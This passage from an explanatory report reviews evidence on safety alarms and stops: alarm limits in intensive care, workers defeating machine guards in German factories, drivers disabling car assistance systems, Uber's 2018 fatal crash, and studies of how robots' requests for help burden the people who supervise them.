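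| Yang and colleagues | Counted on the ward | Nurses' opinions only | Emergency calls, urgent transfers and resuscitations |
| Ron and colleagues | Not an outcome | Observed | Not measured |

Yang and colleagues found no increase in any of their three signs of harm. That makes a large increase in danger unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one. If a unit had 20 resuscitations a year and new alarm settings raised the true rate to 30, comparing the year before the change with the year after would show a statistically significant rise less than a third of the time, because counts this small vary so much by chance.

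Emergency calls are also an ambiguous sign. Staff call the emergency team when they notice a patient getting worse, so a monitor that fails to alert them could lead to fewer calls.

In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) set out to halve the oxygen alarms that resolved by themselves in a unit for newborns. To check safety, they tracked how much time the babies spent in their target oxygen range of 90–95%. This check is more sensitive than counting resuscitations because every monitored hour adds to the figure, so a general decline in oxygen control could show up well before any extra resuscitations. The figure could still look normal if nobody reached one baby in time.

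Two reviews from 2026 suggest that these gaps are typical. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management in Intensive* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) covered nine studies, mostly surveys and improvement projects at single hospitals, and found that they rarely assessed patient outcomes. In one study, alarms became more frequent after staff tailored the limits to individual patients. The review also cites a meta-analysis that found that alarm programmes had only a small overall effect on the number of alarms.

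That small effect and the recalculated reductions of 85% or more measure different things, although they seem to conflict. Many alarm programmes consist largely of training or better sensor care, and leave individual nurses to set the limits. A nurse who tailors a limit to a patient may also tighten it, which can cause more alarms.

*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 publications and warns against treating fewer alarms as proof that staff are watching patients better. It calls for future studies to count important alerts that staff miss or receive late.

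### Why small changes remove so many alarms

Loosening an alarm limit removes more alarms when more readings lie just beyond the old limit. In the data from McGrath and colleagues, 12.3% of oxygen readings were below 90%, but only 0.15% were below 80%. Lowering the limit from 90% to 88% removed about 74 alarms per patient per day, or 37 per percentage point. Lowering it further to 80% removed about 65 more, or 8 per point.

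When an alarm limit is close to a patient's usual reading, ordinary variation sets off alarms because the reading keeps crossing the limit. Moving the limit slightly further away prevents most of these alarms. After that, each further step prevents fewer alarms and delays the warning for a patient who is deteriorating. The same should apply to any threshold set where many readings fall, including a robot's distance limit if people often walk past just inside it.

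This may also explain a disappointing result in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates and improve*, a study of software that showed nurses which alarms kept recurring. Alarms for heart rate, breathing and blood pressure fell, but there was no significant fall in oxygen alarms. The unit had already lowered its oxygen limit to 88% and lengthened the delay to 15 seconds, so the easiest reductions were probably gone. (The second count also fell in the season for flu and other respiratory viruses, which may have added oxygen alarms.)

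Even a large reduction in alarms doesn't show that patients are safer. Suppose a ward has 100 alarms a day, of which five need action, and new settings remove 80 needless alarms and one that needed action. The total falls by 81%, and the share of alarms that need action rises from 5% to 21%, but the monitors no longer alert staff to one of the five problems that need action.

The change helps patients overall only if staff reach enough of the other four in time. If they used to reach 70% of the five in time, or 3.5 a day on average, they now have to reach more than 87.5% of the four to do better. They may not, since the hospital that cut its alarms by more than 70% saw no faster responses four months later.

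## Overriding and disabling safeguards in factories and cars

Many factory workers whose machines won't run with a guard open find a way round the guard. German safety specialists estimate that workers have disabled safeguards on more than a quarter of machines, at least for some jobs. Workers usually do this because the safeguard gets in the way of their work, which can happen even if it never makes a false stop. Drivers make similar choices about the warnings and automatic brakes in their cars, and researchers can look up those settings instead of asking for estimates.

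### How many safeguards do workers defeat?

Engineers call a safeguard "defeated" when someone has made it ineffective, whether for one job or permanently. A machine's guard door often has a metal tongue that fits into a switch on the frame, and the machine runs only while the tongue is in the switch. A worker can unscrew the tongue, or get a spare, and leave it in the switch so that the machine runs with the door open.

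For *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues collected 940 questionnaires about workers defeating protective devices on machines in German metalworking. About two-thirds came from inspectors and safety specialists, and the rest from other people on training courses. On average, respondents estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14.1% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 22.7%, or about 37% in total.

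That figure is a share of devices, but some summaries report it as a share of machines. The press release on the website of DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives it as 37% or more of all stationary industrial machines. *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices* (Tomei, 2012), a column by a Canadian safety engineer, correctly gives it as a share of protective elements.

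The share of guards defeated can differ greatly from the share of machines affected. Suppose 100 machines have three guards each, and workers have defeated 111 of the 300 guards, or 37%. Those 111 guards could all be on 37 machines, or spread so that every machine has at least one. If machines have similar numbers of guards, it is fair to infer that at least 37% of machines have a defeated guard, but nobody asked the respondents about machines.

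The insurers did ask about machines in a later survey, which ran from 2020 to 2022 and covered all industries. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* gives the answers of 839 people, most of them safety specialists:

| | 2006 study | 2020–22 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Industries | Metalworking | All |
| Share of | Protective devices | Machines |
| Defeated permanently | 14.1% | 10.0% |
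| Defeated temporarily | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Total | 36.8% | 27.2% |

The later estimate in the bottom row is almost ten percentage points lower, but the two studies are not directly comparable because they counted different things in different industries. In wood and metal companies, the nearest match to the 2006 sample, the later estimate was 39.6% of machines. Defeating safeguards may still have become rarer, as 57.3% of the later respondents believed (18.5% thought it had become more common).

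All these figures are observers' estimates. In 2006 the companies' own safety specialists estimated that about 32% of devices were defeated, while the insurers' inspectors estimated 38%. Individual answers varied far more, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around an average of 23% for temporary defeating. Workers have reason to hide a defeated guard from an inspector, which would make the estimates too low. But DGUV recruited respondents at safety fairs, in seminars and through social media, and people who had seen a lot of defeating may have been more willing to answer, which would make the estimates too high.

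### Why they do it

Apfeld and colleagues asked their respondents for reasons and sorted the 1,605 answers into eleven groups. The largest was saving time, with 353 answers. Convenience had 238, pressure of time or performance 226, and poor ergonomics of the machine or safeguard 177. None of the groups was for false stops or distrust of the safeguard. Some false stops may be counted under "saving time", since repeated needless stops waste time, but if they were a leading cause, safety specialists would probably have named them.

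Inspectors also filled in a longer questionnaire about 202 cases in which they found a defeated safeguard or an employee pointed one out. Judging by DGUV's chapters on these cases, the safeguards were more like obstacles than faulty alarms. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly), the inspectors and staff gave the highest rating, 2.6, to the complaint that the safeguard blocked the view of the work. Limiting what the machine could be used for scored 2.06, slowing the work 2.01 and interrupting it 1.98.

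Sometimes the worker had no other way to do the job. Where someone had defeated a safeguard to set up the machine or run it in normal automatic mode, about 30 to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do that work with the safeguard on. For example, a machinist who has to watch the tool touch the metal can't do so through an opaque door that stops the machine when it opens. The stop works as the designer intended, so a better sensor on the door wouldn't help.

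The later survey points the same way. When DGUV asked for which tasks people most often defeat safeguards, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52.1% setting up and adjusting, and 51.1% repairs. These are jobs in which somebody needs to be close to a moving machine. (False stops could still contribute, because every one of them gives the worker a fault to look into.)

The type of safeguard matters as well:

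| Type of safeguard | Respondents who said people defeat it frequently or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as doors with a switch | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers and pressure mats | 14.9% |

Light barriers are among the safeguards that people defeat least, which is some evidence against the idea that automatic stops drive people to disable them. A light barrier halts the machine when something breaks its beam, so it works much more like a robot's distance sensor than a door does. One explanation, from the 2006 study, is that such devices act only when there is real danger and otherwise stay out of the worker's way, whereas a door is in the way all day.

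A robot's sensors would have the same advantage only if they made few false stops. At its strict threshold, the example arm makes a false stop about once a minute, which is probably more annoying than a door. The comparison is also weak because contactless devices are usually harder to defeat than a switch with a loose tongue, which may be why people leave them alone. The 202 inspected cases included 117 defeated electromechanical switches, four light barriers and no laser scanners, but nobody recorded how many of each the factories had.

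In a commentary printed with the 2006 study, a maker of safety switches describes a guard door that sags with age until its tongue no longer reaches the switch. The machine then won't run even though the door is shut, which is an invalid stop, and if this happens often, somebody is more likely to defeat the switch. Machine Design's *Defeat the Safety Interlock, Lose a Hand* (2014) also lists false switch actuation and unreliable switches among the common excuses for defeating interlocks, along with convenience and output. These sources show that false stops can lead people to disable safeguards, but neither gives numbers on how often this happens, and the switch maker has a commercial interest because it sells switches that tolerate a sagging door.

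A case from the carmaker Audi, in the same study, shows the more usual pattern. Workers at manually operated presses were supposed to close off the back of the press with a movable grille that plugged into a switch. The grille worked properly, but some workers used a dummy plug instead so that they could reach in and clear scrap without stopping production. According to Audi's safety engineer, the practice ended when the company changed to automated presses, which ran more reliably and left workers little reason to reach in.

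### Why the guard stays off

Defeating a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average, and roughly three-quarters of cases needed no special tool or key. Workers and inspectors estimated that clearing a fault would take an average of 59% longer with the safeguard in place, although individual estimates ranged from no difference to 600% longer.

These averages show why workers are tempted to defeat guards. A fault that takes 10 minutes to clear with the guard defeated takes about 16 with it working, so the worker recovers the 12 minutes after two faults, provided the guard stays defeated in between. In more than two-thirds of the inspected cases where someone had defeated a safeguard for a special task, it was still defeated when the machine went back to automatic running. Nearly all of these safeguards could have gone back into service quickly.

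That seems to conflict with the later survey, in which temporary defeating was more common. The inspectors' sample may explain the difference, because inspectors rarely see a guard that somebody defeats for only ten minutes.

Workers also thought the practice was fairly safe. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the danger at 2.5, while inspectors or safety specialists rated it at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues attribute this to experience, because someone who has reached past a missing guard a thousand times without injury comes to think that nothing will ever happen. But a worker learns almost nothing about a rare hazard from that experience. If one reach in 100,000 severed a finger, a worker who had made 1,000 reaches would have a 99% chance of never having lost a finger that way.

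Defeated safeguards lead to injuries, but it is hard to count how many. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses at the 202 machines, though not all of them resulted from the defeated safeguard. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) cites a figure of about 10,000 injuries a year from defeated safeguards. This figure presumably rests on estimates too, since the insurers' accident statistics had no separate entry for tampering, at least in 2006.

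### Managers who look away

Half of the respondents in the later survey (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. Only 16.9% could say with certainty that there had been none. DGUV then compared companies where managers tolerated defeating with companies where they did not:

| | Managers tolerate it | Managers do not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a defeated safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
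| Permanently defeated | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents who knew of an accident caused by it | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV takes this as a sign that managers have a lot of influence. That is probably right, since a supervisor who cares more about output than about safeguards can make defeating them part of the job. In 14% of the 2006 cases, management or colleagues expected the operator to defeat the safeguard.

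But the comparison exaggerates the effect to some degree. Managers can only tolerate the defeating of guards where it happens, so companies with no defeated guards are unlikely to appear in the left-hand column. Some respondents also oversee many companies, so they are more likely to have seen both a tolerant manager and an accident. Company size may also explain part of the link. Respondents in companies with fewer than 50 employees reported tolerance more often than those in large companies (59.1% against 45%) and estimated that a larger share of machines had defeated safeguards (37.1% against 23.1%), perhaps because small companies have older machines or nobody whose job is safety.

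The finding is a reason not to read too much into a count of disabled sensors on robots. If two factories run the same arm with the same rate of false stops, but workers in only one tape over the scanner, the foreman may explain the difference.

### Assessing the incentive before anyone acts on it

*Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, published by the German accident insurers' association DGUV, gives design shortcomings in a machine's safety concept as the most common reason people bypass safeguards. It treats a machine that gives people a strong incentive to bypass its safeguards as unsafe, even if every guard works.

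The insurers' research institute developed an assessment to find such machines, which is now part of EN ISO 14119, the standard for switches and locks on guards. DGUV's *A new app* (2018) explains the procedure. People who know the machine list its operating modes, its protective devices and every task workers do in the area each device protects. For each combination of device and task, they ask whether the machine's operating mode permits the task and whether a worker can do it without defeating the device. If either answer is no, the machine counts as unsafe regardless of anything else.

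If both answers are yes, the assessors then ask what a worker would gain by defeating the device. Even a very small benefit counts as an incentive, and they rank the benefits to judge how strong the incentive is. Tomei lists eleven possible benefits, including faster work, a better view, less walking and fewer interruptions. He suggests scoring each one and also looking at the total, since several slight benefits can add up to a strong incentive.

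Applied to a robot arm whose scanner halts it when anyone comes within two metres, the assessment might start like this:

| Task | Permitted and possible with the scanner on? | Gain from defeating the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Loading parts from outside the zone | Yes | No halts when colleagues walk past |
| Removing a jammed part | Yes, while the arm stands still | Hardly any |
| Watching from close up as the gripper seats a part | No | The job becomes possible |

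The last row makes this cell unsafe, however good the scanner is. The usual remedy would be a special mode in which the arm moves slowly while somebody watches. The first row covers false stops, which an assessment during design could easily miss. A designer can tell from a drawing that a door will block the view, but the number of false stops depends on dust, footpaths and whether somebody entered the right weight for the part. DGUV's *MaSeM*, the current web version of the tool, can also be used on a machine already in service, and for a robot that second assessment would probably be more informative.

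### What a robot maker tells its customers

People are often tempted to restart a stopped robot arm without checking it, or to have a program restart it. Universal Robots treats ignoring protective stops as abuse of the robot, which voids the warranty. The company wants a person to find the cause of each stop and then restart the arm deliberately. If the arm hit something, that person should remove the obstacle and check that everyone is out of the way. If it hit nothing, the arm is working too close to its limits, and someone should change the program, for instance by making the arm accelerate more gently.

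The company also says that an application with daily protective stops is badly designed and needs modifying. This is a demanding standard, and the arm with the wrong weight setting, which stopped every ten minutes, would break it with about fifty stops in a shift. The standard sensibly makes the engineer responsible, because the worker who presses the button usually can't change the program. But the engineer may never see the stops, and automatic resetting removes the worker who does.

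A robot maker has its own reasons to blame the application rather than the arm, and its advice is about collisions and overloaded movements. Where a scanner stops the arm for passers-by, the program may be fine and the fault may be a footpath that runs too close. Even so, a factory that gets the same false stop every day needs to fix the cause, which telling workers to be more patient won't do.

### Which driver aids people switch off

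Safety specialists' estimates are quite uncertain, but direct observations are available for cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, sends observers to dealerships to check the settings of cars that owners have brought in for service.

*Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (The Day, 2017) reports that in an early round covering 184 Hondas, only a third had their lane departure system on, but all except one had forward collision warning on. The owners evidently didn't object to warnings in general. In a later round covering nine makes, 51% of cars had their lane systems on.

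Lane departure warnings sound much more often than forward collision warnings, and the danger they concern is less obvious. They sound when the car crosses a line without a turn signal, and many drivers change lanes without signalling, so a warning can be accurate even though the driver meant to cross. In IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, the lead researcher, Ian Reagan, points out that these alerts can sound fairly often in ordinary driving with no imminent danger. They are the car's equivalent of nuisance stops.

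Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, repeated the observations in 2023 on cars from six makers around Washington, DC:

| System | Cars observed | Switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 293 | 93% |
| Lane departure warning or steering | 2,384 | 87% |
| Visual speed warning | 1,214 | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | 763 | 14% |

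Use of lane systems had risen from 51% to 87%. Part of the rise came from the new sample, about two-thirds of which was Mazdas and Volvos, whose owners nearly all leave the system on. But use also rose within each of three brands, Ford, Honda and Volvo, so the cars or their drivers had changed too.

Cox and colleagues point to several design changes. Most newer systems steer the car back into its lane as well as warning the driver. Cars with this function were 54% more likely to have the system on than cars with a warning alone, though there were only 22 of the latter. Many systems now vibrate the steering wheel instead of beeping. In about half of the cars, the driver had to go through a settings menu to switch the system off, and those systems were 15% more likely to be on than systems with a button.

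So carmakers got many more drivers to keep a protection on partly by making it more useful and less irritating, though not necessarily more accurate. Accuracy seems to matter too. Cox and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers found a lane warning more agreeable when it gave fewer false warnings. The menu is a more doubtful success because, although it keeps the system on, an observer at a dealership can't tell whether the driver still pays attention to it.

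The audible speed warning looks like the most unpopular aid, even though the driver usually is speeding when it sounds. That would fit the evidence from factories, where people defeat safeguards that work as intended. But drivers didn't necessarily switch the warning off themselves. At least one Mazda model leaves the factory with it off, and only 2% of the Mazdas had the audible warning on, perhaps because many owners never opened the menu.

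Drivers who did use the audible warning tended to allow themselves more leeway. About 53% of them had it set to begin at the speed limit, compared with about 70% of those who had only a visual warning, and they more often chose a setting at least 10 miles per hour over it. Some people who might otherwise disable the system will loosen its threshold instead. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) suggests that carmakers could set audible warnings to start at 5 or 10 miles per hour over the limit for that reason.

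### When a car brakes for nothing

Emergency braking is the driver aid most like a robot's protective stop, because it acts without the driver's approval. Its 93% figure is encouraging but comes from an unusual group of cars. In most of the newer cars from these makers, emergency braking either can't be switched off or comes back on at every start, so Cox and colleagues could check only 293 cars in which an "off" setting lasts. Some were Ford F-150 pickups, whose owners may have a snowplough on the front bumper that interferes with the sensors. Emergency braking was off in 14% of the F-150s.

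A false stop on a motorway can cause harm, since the driver behind may not react in time. In February 2022 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of sudden braking while driver assistance was on. The same month it opened another into about 1.7 million Hondas, with 278 complaints of emergency braking when nothing was in the way. Six of the Honda complaints alleged a collision with minor injuries.

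That is about one complaint for every 1,200 Teslas and one for every 6,100 Hondas. Neither figure measures how often the cars brake falsely, because most drivers startled by their car never report it to a government agency, and some who do may have missed a real hazard. Publicity also increases the number of complaints. The complaints show that false braking happens on public roads and sometimes hurts people, but they can't be used to work out whether a given car brakes falsely once a year or once in its lifetime.

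UN Regulation No. 152, which applies in the European Union and many other countries, requires carmakers to design automatic emergency braking so that it avoids activating when a driver would see no impending collision. If a car lets the driver switch the system off, this must take at least two deliberate actions, and the system must come back on the next time the car starts. In the terms used for factory safeguards, the regulation allows temporary defeating but not permanent defeating.

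The US rule that NHTSA adopted in April 2024 includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The emergency braking system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, in either test. The rule also generally bars controls whose only purpose is to switch emergency braking off. These two tests can't measure how often a car will brake falsely over years of driving, but they rule out a system that passes its crash tests by braking for everything.

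### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 findings provide a clear example of engineers making a machine slower to stop because it stopped too readily.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. It registered that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

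It then did nothing for a second. Uber's engineers had programmed this delay, which they called "action suppression", because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. When the second was up, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software was designed not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision, so it sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently. Uber also kept Volvo's built-in emergency braking switched off whenever its own software was driving.

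At about 40 miles per hour, a car covers 18 metres in a second, so it was about 21.5 metres from her when the software registered the danger. A normal car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, would need nearly 23 metres to stop. Immediate braking would not quite have stopped the car in time, but it could have cut the speed at impact to roughly 10 miles per hour, ignoring the moment brakes need to build up pressure, and people struck at that speed are far more likely to survive.

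The delay left the operator as the backup, but the operator was looking at a phone. The board named that distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing cause. A person who sits for hours in a car that nearly always drives correctly is in much the same position as the worker beside a quiet robot arm. Engineers who make a machine slower to stop rely more on the person watching it, even though that person may become less attentive.

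Uber took its test cars off public roads for about nine months. It removed the one-second delay, let the software brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and left Volvo's emergency braking on while Uber's own system drove. It later sold the self-driving division to Aurora.

The delay was the same kind of fix as the 15 seconds that hospitals add to an oxygen alarm, and it was no less reasonable in itself. But a patient whose oxygen is falling slowly usually has minutes to spare, whereas Uber's software detected the danger so late that the one-second delay used up five-sixths of the time left.

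## What it costs a person to be interrupted by a robot

Robots can wear people out even when every stop and request for help is justified. Suppose one person supervises 12 warehouse robots, and each has good reason to ask for help five times an hour. If a request takes 45 seconds to deal with, the supervisor spends 45 minutes of every hour on them. With 16 robots the requests would fill the whole hour, and with 20 the supervisor would have to leave a fifth of them unanswered.

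Interruption fatigue is the growing burden of breaking off from one's work. Unlike alarm fatigue, it can build up even if every interruption is necessary. A supervisor may believe every request and still stop answering. In that case, a more accurate sensor wouldn't help. The robots would have to ask less often or make requests that take less time.

*Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment in which 140 people played an office computer technician hurrying from room to room, while a mail robot sometimes asked to be led to its destination. Participants ignored 45.3% of the 1,260 requests and led the robot to the right room in 29.3%. How often the robot asked made no significant difference when participants had free time, but the busier they were, the less they helped a robot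 that asked often.

The robot needed directions, so its requests weren't false alarms, though one participant thought it should have known the layout. Help didn't fall steadily as requests became more frequent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Participants also lost nothing by ignoring the robot, whereas answering it is part of a supervisor's job.

### Where the time goes

Pressing the restart button is usually the quickest part of dealing with a stopped robot. Suppose a worker is fitting screws to a gearbox when a nearby arm halts. The worker might take 2 seconds to notice, 8 to put down the screwdriver and walk over, 15 to read the fault code and look for the cause, 3 to restart the arm, and 12 to get back and work out which screw comes next. The interruption lasts 40 seconds, and a faster restart button would save at most 3 of them.

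*A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) cites research that traces the delay caused by an interruption to two switches, one to the interrupting task and one back to the original. According to *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), some researchers measure the burden of an interruption solely by the resumption lag, which is the time people take to get back to their own task. That measure is too narrow for someone helping a robot, because the person also has to find out what is wrong.

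How hard it is to help a robot depends on what the person already knows. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) built an online game in which people wrote help requests for a robot and other people tried to carry them out, for instance by connecting two of its parts. Some helpers saw labels for the parts, rooms or controls, and others got the same request without them. Helpers with labels succeeded 76.2% of the time. Those without labels succeeded 47.9% of the time and reported a higher workload.

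The parts in the repair task had invented names such as "Vornak", and uninformed helpers did better when the request also described the part's shape or colour. A bare fault code on a robot's control panel poses much the same problem for someone who doesn't know what it means. The gap was smaller for requests written by language models (73.9% against 57.5%), but Ekpo and colleagues collected those results separately, with different helpers.

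### Interruptions in the middle of a task

The same interruption disrupts people more in the middle of a task than between tasks. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people 18 short computer tasks, such as adding numbers or counting words, and interrupted them 12 times with a news summary or a decision about shares. The interruptions came about halfway through a task for half of the participants and between tasks for the rest.

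| | Interrupted mid-task | Interrupted between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the interrupted task | 3–27% | None detected |
| Errors per 10 tasks | About 2 | About 1 |
| Annoyance (1 to 25) | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Rise in anxiety (on a scale from 20 to 80) | 11.7 | 6.3 |

The extra time, excluding the interruption itself, averaged 3 to 4.4 seconds, about a fifth of the interruption's length. Counting and adding slowed the most (27% and 24%) and filling in a form the least (3%), presumably because a running total is easy to lose. A worker tightening bolts in a fixed order could lose their place in the same way.

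People in the mid-task group made about as many errors on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that these people were holding back some attention for the next interruption. If that's right, a robot that often interrupts people also makes their work worse between interruptions, and multiplying the number of stops by the seconds lost to each would understate the harm.

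An experiment with a physical robot found much less harm. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023), 30 students memorised ten words and walked to a work station, and a robot sometimes asked where they were going so that it could bring the right pen. Students remembered about 7.5 words whether or not the robot asked. They rated the robot as less helpful when it asked, usually by less than one point out of five. Whether it asked at the start or in the middle of the walk made no significant difference.

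This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to. The students were already remembering the ten words when they set off, so neither moment was a natural break. The question and answer took only about five seconds, and the student didn't have to diagnose anything. The lower ratings are also slightly suspect because the trial without a question always came first, when the students were fresh.

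Timing also seems to matter outside the laboratory. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed software developers for five days while an AI assistant offered unrequested help 229 times. The developers accepted the help most readily when they had just finished a piece of code and often found it intrusive during focused work.

A robot could separate the stop from the call for attention. An arm that detects a person has to halt at once, but one that has only dropped a part could wait to beep until the worker finishes the current gearbox. If a gearbox takes two minutes, the arm would stand idle for an extra minute on average. That delay would be worthwhile for a household robot but not on a busy production line. Waiting to beep would be dangerous after a contact stop, since the arm may be pressing against somebody.

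### A robot that learned when to ask

Whether a robot should ask for help also depends on whether the person can do anything useful. Jiang, Paris and colleagues, most of them at the Australian research agency CSIRO, trained an exploring robot to take this into account (*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, 2026). They compared it with a fixed rule that raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or when the area it had explored hadn't grown for 10 seconds.

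The training data came from 134 recorded runs in simulated tunnels, where people had sometimes helped by marking a point for the robot to head for. The software learned from these runs to estimate how much progress the robot would make with and without help. Training rewarded alerts that led to progress and penalised those where the help achieved nothing or the robot got moving again before anyone helped. The resulting policy sent alerts mostly when the robot was unlikely to manage alone, and more often when help was likely to work.

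Twenty participants then supervised a real four-legged robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot, as it explored an outdoor area. Each did three ten-minute sessions in random order, one without alerts, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned policy. Throughout, they also had to check pictures of objects the robot had detected.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
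| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy did significantly better than both alternatives on area and workload. It mainly cut unsuccessful alerts. Multiplying the averages gives roughly nine unsuccessful alerts per session under the fixed rule and four under the learned policy, while successful alerts fell only from about eight to seven. Trust didn't differ significantly among the three conditions.

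Participants reported the highest workload in the session where the robot never interrupted them. Without alerts, they had to keep checking the map for signs that it had stopped, slowed down or returned to areas it had already covered. They reported a lower workload even when the robot followed the fixed rule and interrupted them every 35 seconds on average. Designers who count only interruptions will therefore overlook the effort of monitoring the robot.

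An interruption may be welcome during demanding work if the alternative is to keep checking the robot, which complicates the advice to leave busy people alone. The learned policy used information about the robot, its surroundings and its past requests, but not about what the supervisor was doing. Participants still said that alerts helped most when they were absorbed in the pictures.

A robot's request for help can also keep a worried supervisor from taking over. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied people supervising a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. They estimated from the behaviour of 33 participants that, in difficult cases, people with high trust let the robot carry on 94% of the time and people with low trust only 43%. When the robot asked for help in such a case, low trust seemed to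 become high trust 13% of the time, but the estimated error was 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero.

In a second experiment, 18 participants reached a median score of 84 with a robot that asked in difficult cases when their estimated trust was low, and 69 with one that never asked. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, which gave a point for every request and nothing for a takeover.

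### Calls to busy hospital staff

In a hospital, the software that assigns deliveries can determine whether a robot's requests for help reach people at a quiet moment or a busy one. A delivery robot needs people to load it, receive the item and sometimes clean it, so each trip brings two or three justified requests. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated two such robots using 33,079 transport requests recorded at a German university hospital.

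One rule assigned a trip to a robot when a forecast showed that doing so would reduce delays across the whole queue, taking into account the staff time the robot would need. Robots reduce delays mainly when the queue is long, which is when the human transporters are busy. Where transporters also had to serve the robots, 46% of robot trips under this rule began when no transporter was free, compared with 18% when about the same number of trips were assigned at random.

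Siwek and Świetlicka then added a simple check, which allowed a trip only if idle workers were available to load the robot and receive the item:

| | Forecast rule | Random assignment | Forecast rule with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot trips per day | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Calls to staff per day | 6.5 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Trips begun with no transporter free | 46% | 18% | 21% |
| Weighted delay per request (minutes) | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.99 |
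| Staff time saved per day (minutes) | 11.9 | 14.2 | 6.5 |

In this model, the check nearly halved the calls and also reduced delays, so sparing busy staff didn't make the service worse. But most of the improvement came from using the robots less, and deliveries by people alone had the shortest delays (0.97 minutes). When transporters did all the loading and receiving, the forecast rule nominally saved 4.7 minutes of staff time a day, but the transporters still had to put off as much of their other work as they did without robots.

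The simulation is better evidence about timing than about fatigue. With 62 transporter shifts a day, even the rule that produced 100 calls would interrupt each transporter less than twice per shift on average. The simulated workers also answered every call and lost only the minutes it took. Real staff might finish what they were doing first, or carry the item themselves next time.

### One press instead of an explanation

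The person can also interrupt the robot and leave most of the diagnosis to it. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano et al., 2026) tested this with a robot waiter in a mock restaurant. If the robot picked up the wrong drink, a customer could press one button on a tablet. A language model then inferred the likely mistake from the order and the steps so far, and made a new plan.

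The robot completed 21 of 38 orders (55%) without the button and 43 of 50 (86%) with it. Customers' average anxiety rating also fell, from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 5. But the button saved only eight orders, and without those the robot would still have completed 35 of 50 (70%). About half of the improvement in the completion rate must therefore have come from something else, perhaps luck or the different customers in the two tests.

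Over 90% of the customers who had a button never pressed it. Terashima and colleagues suggest that just having a way to correct the robot made people less anxious. This is plausible, but customers who saw fewer mistakes would also have been calmer.

The button saves customers from explaining a mistake, but they still have to notice it, and some didn't. Restaurant customers watch the robot because it is bringing their drink. A supervisor with other work would have to go back to checking the map to catch mistakes.

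The idea also doesn't carry over easily to safety stops. It does no harm if a customer never learns why the robot picked up the wrong drink, but a worker who restarts an arm needs to know why it stopped. Designers should make it faster to find out why, and be wary of removing that step.

### Do people give up on a robot that interrupts them?

These experiments show that people ignore requests, work less accurately and think less of a robot that interrupts them, but none measured whether people later disabled its alerts or abandoned it. Bailey and Konstan told participants to attend to every interruption immediately. Jiang and colleagues' participants could ignore an alert, but they had only ten minutes with each version, hardly long enough to tire of it. The restaurant customers didn't have to work with the robot again the next day.

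The nearest evidence comes from hospitals that used delivery robots in daily work. Siwek and Świetlicka cite a field study by Mutlu and Forlizzi in which staff in one unit welcomed a robot and staff in another resented the same model, depending on their workload and how much the robot interrupted them. Resentment could well lead to disuse, but a hospital may keep a robot its nurses dislike, because the nurses don't decide what the hospital buys.

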